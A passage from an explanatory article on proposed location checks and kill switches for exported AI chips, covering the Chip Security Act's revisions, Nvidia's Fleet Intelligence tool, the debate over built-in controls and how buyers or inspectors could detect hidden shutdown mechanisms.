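A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay the answer from a chip that is where it should be. Smugglers can't make a signal travel faster, but they might extract the chip's secret key and use it in another machine near the server. They could also disconnect the chip, which would then stop answering.

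If the answer to a location check is late or missing, the server may only alert the maker or a government, and the chip keeps working. If the chip's firmware shuts it down instead, the check acts as a kill switch, in this case a geofence, which disables the chip outside an approved area. The difference could be a few lines of firmware, so a buyer who accepts location checks may still reasonably worry about a shutdown.

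### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported AI chips. It also required the department to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip is doing.

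The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that chip companies would in effect have to install a kill switch. The bill itself required only a study of such methods. But the department would then have had to require any mechanism it found appropriate, so a kill switch could have become mandatory.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists among the changes a clause to keep the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. In June, Huizenga offered a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill. It differs from the 2025 Senate text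 in several ways:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Purpose of the required mechanism | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Methods named in the text | None in particular | On-site audits, statements from a trusted company, location checks by ping |
| Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Yes | Not mentioned |
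| Further mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |
| Clause on kill switches | None | The Act does not direct the department to require them |

Under the clause on kill switches, nobody may read the Act as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch or a geofence. The clause contains no outright ban, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates it when it claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Companies could still add one voluntarily, and the Secretary would keep any powers under other export laws. The planned study of later improvements also covers any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, though a court might well decide that the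 clause rules out a kill switch there too.

Under a related clause, the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Any required location checks would therefore probably run in software or firmware, using the chips' existing circuits, and images of the silicon would not reveal them.

Some critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random, so owners could hide the evidence before an inspector arrived. Inspections are also only one of several options the department can choose from.

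The Act was most recently included in the defence bill for 2027. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills. House negotiators released the defence bill's full text on 8 December. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, it includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and the House could vote within days. The requirements were not yet law at that point, and their final wording may differ from the June text.

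### Nvidia's own location requirement

Nvidia introduced a location requirement before Congress had passed one. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

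In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement later that month makes Foster's account more believable, but it doesn't show that the tool would work against smugglers who tamper with it.

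Nvidia's earlier blog post contrasted hardware kill switches with "optional software features, controlled by the user", but the software is no longer optional for overseas neoclouds. However, Nvidia has presented the tool as a way to locate chips, and none of these reports describes it as able to disable them.

### The argument over built-in controls

Supporters of built-in controls want to stop chips from reaching buyers barred by export rules. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes large-scale smuggling as a threat to those rules. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, wants assurance that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military. The 2025 bill also offered buyers a benefit, because reliable checks might let the United States relax its export rules and ship more chips to allies.

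Some researchers also hope to use controls on AI chips to verify international agreements. If rival governments could check how much computing each other's AI projects used, they could agree to limits without relying on promises. Both sides would have to trust the mechanism, so they would need to be able to inspect it.

Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and an attacker who learned how to use the switch could disable all of them. This concern is realistic, since the key that Skorobogatov and Woods extracted from the ProASIC3 unlocked every chip of that type.

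But Nvidia's signed firmware already creates a similar risk. Anyone who stole the signing key could write malicious firmware that the chips would accept, though they would still have to get it installed. Nvidia's argument is strongest against a switch that anyone on the internet can reach, and much weaker against a location check that only responds to a server's request. A badly written check could still contain bugs or reveal where sensitive computers are.

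Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and whose keys officials could recover. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating official access. A 16-bit checksum protected the data that officials needed, but it had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could find fake data that passed. The episode supports Nvidia's claim that governments can design such controls badly and that buyers will distrust them. It also suggests that determined owners may be able to get around the controls.

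Foreign buyers can believe what Nvidia said about its chips in 2025 and still distrust them. Nvidia has to obey American law, and a future government could order it to withhold licences or write disabling firmware. The same concern applies to anyone who depends on another country for AI chips, including future customers of Chinese manufacturers.

### What a buyer could check

A buyer's best protection against a remote shutdown is to control what reaches the chip. An H20 can connect to the internet only through the server it is installed in. The buyer can keep the servers on a closed network and record all traffic that crosses its boundary. Encryption may hide what a message contains, but an unexplained connection to an outside address is still a reason to investigate. A hidden radio receiver would bypass these controls, but the buyer could look for one by X-raying the chip's package.

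The buyer can also try each firmware update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. This would catch an update that disables every chip immediately. It could miss one that checks for particular serial numbers or waits several months, so the test machines should include chips from different deliveries and run for as long as the buyer can wait. Updates often fix security holes, so a delay leaves the other machines vulnerable for longer.

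To check for expiring licences and date-based timers, the buyer can run a few chips without any outside connection, some of them with the server's date set years ahead. Chips that need a licence or react to the date should stop. To get six months' warning of a timer that counts operating hours, the buyer can start a few chips six months before the rest, because those would fail first. Neither test would help against a chip that keeps its own tamper-proof calendar and stops on a fixed date.

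Guessing a shutdown command is hopeless if the chip requires a valid signature. Breaking a common signature scheme would take roughly 2^128 steps, or about 10^22 years at a billion steps per second. The owner could still find the command by reading the firmware, but makers often encrypt parts of it. Nvidia has published source code for part of its GPU driver since 2022, but not for the firmware that runs on the chip.

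Looking for a switch in the silicon is much harder, because the buyer has no layout to compare it with. Heise describes the H20 as a slimmed-down H100, so a Chinese laboratory could make a more limited comparison between the H20 and an H100 sold elsewhere. An extra circuit found only in the H20 would be very suspicious. If the two chips matched, the laboratory could rule out special silicon for China in the areas it had examined. It would not detect a switch that Nvidia had put into both chips.

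A closed network also can't fully protect chips that serve the public. Anyone can type text into a chatbot, and the text reaches the chip as numbers. A particular sequence of those numbers might trigger a hidden circuit. Such a trigger would be unreliable, because the attacker would have to predict how the buyer's software converts and arranges the text, but nobody can rule it out by watching the network.

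### What disclosure and inspection would add

Nvidia could let outsiders read its firmware's source code and compile it themselves. If their result matched the released version bit for bit, apart from the signature, they would know they had read the right code. The buyer would also need to know that the chip runs only this firmware. A chip can report a signed fingerprint of the code it has loaded, but Nvidia also designs the circuits that make the report. Inspectors could partly check what the chip runs by photographing the memory that holds its start-up code, which covers only a small area. Reverse engineers have read such memories from pictures of older chips, though it would be harder on a current one.

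Publishing one clean version of the firmware wouldn't prevent a malicious update later. The chip could reject any firmware that isn't on a public list, so that Nvidia couldn't send a special version to one customer without leaving a record. Or it could require the buyer's signature on each update as well as Nvidia's. Either rule would also have to cover licences and other commands, or Nvidia could disable the chip without changing its firmware.

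Britain tried outside inspection with another foreign supplier. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, opened a centre in England where staff examined its products, and British officials later joined a board to oversee the work. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. One reason was that the inspectors couldn't confirm that the source code they had read would produce the software running in British networks. An inspection centre for AI chips would need a way to confirm from the start that the source code it reads produces the software the chips run.

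Inspectors could also ask for the chip's RTL and layout. They could search the circuits that control clocks, resets and fuses for undocumented inputs, and try to prove that a failed location check can't affect those circuits. Nvidia has strong reasons to refuse, since these files are among its most valuable secrets and American export law might prevent it from showing them to Chinese officials. A neutral laboratory could examine the files and publish only its conclusions, but China and the United States would have to agree on one they both trust.
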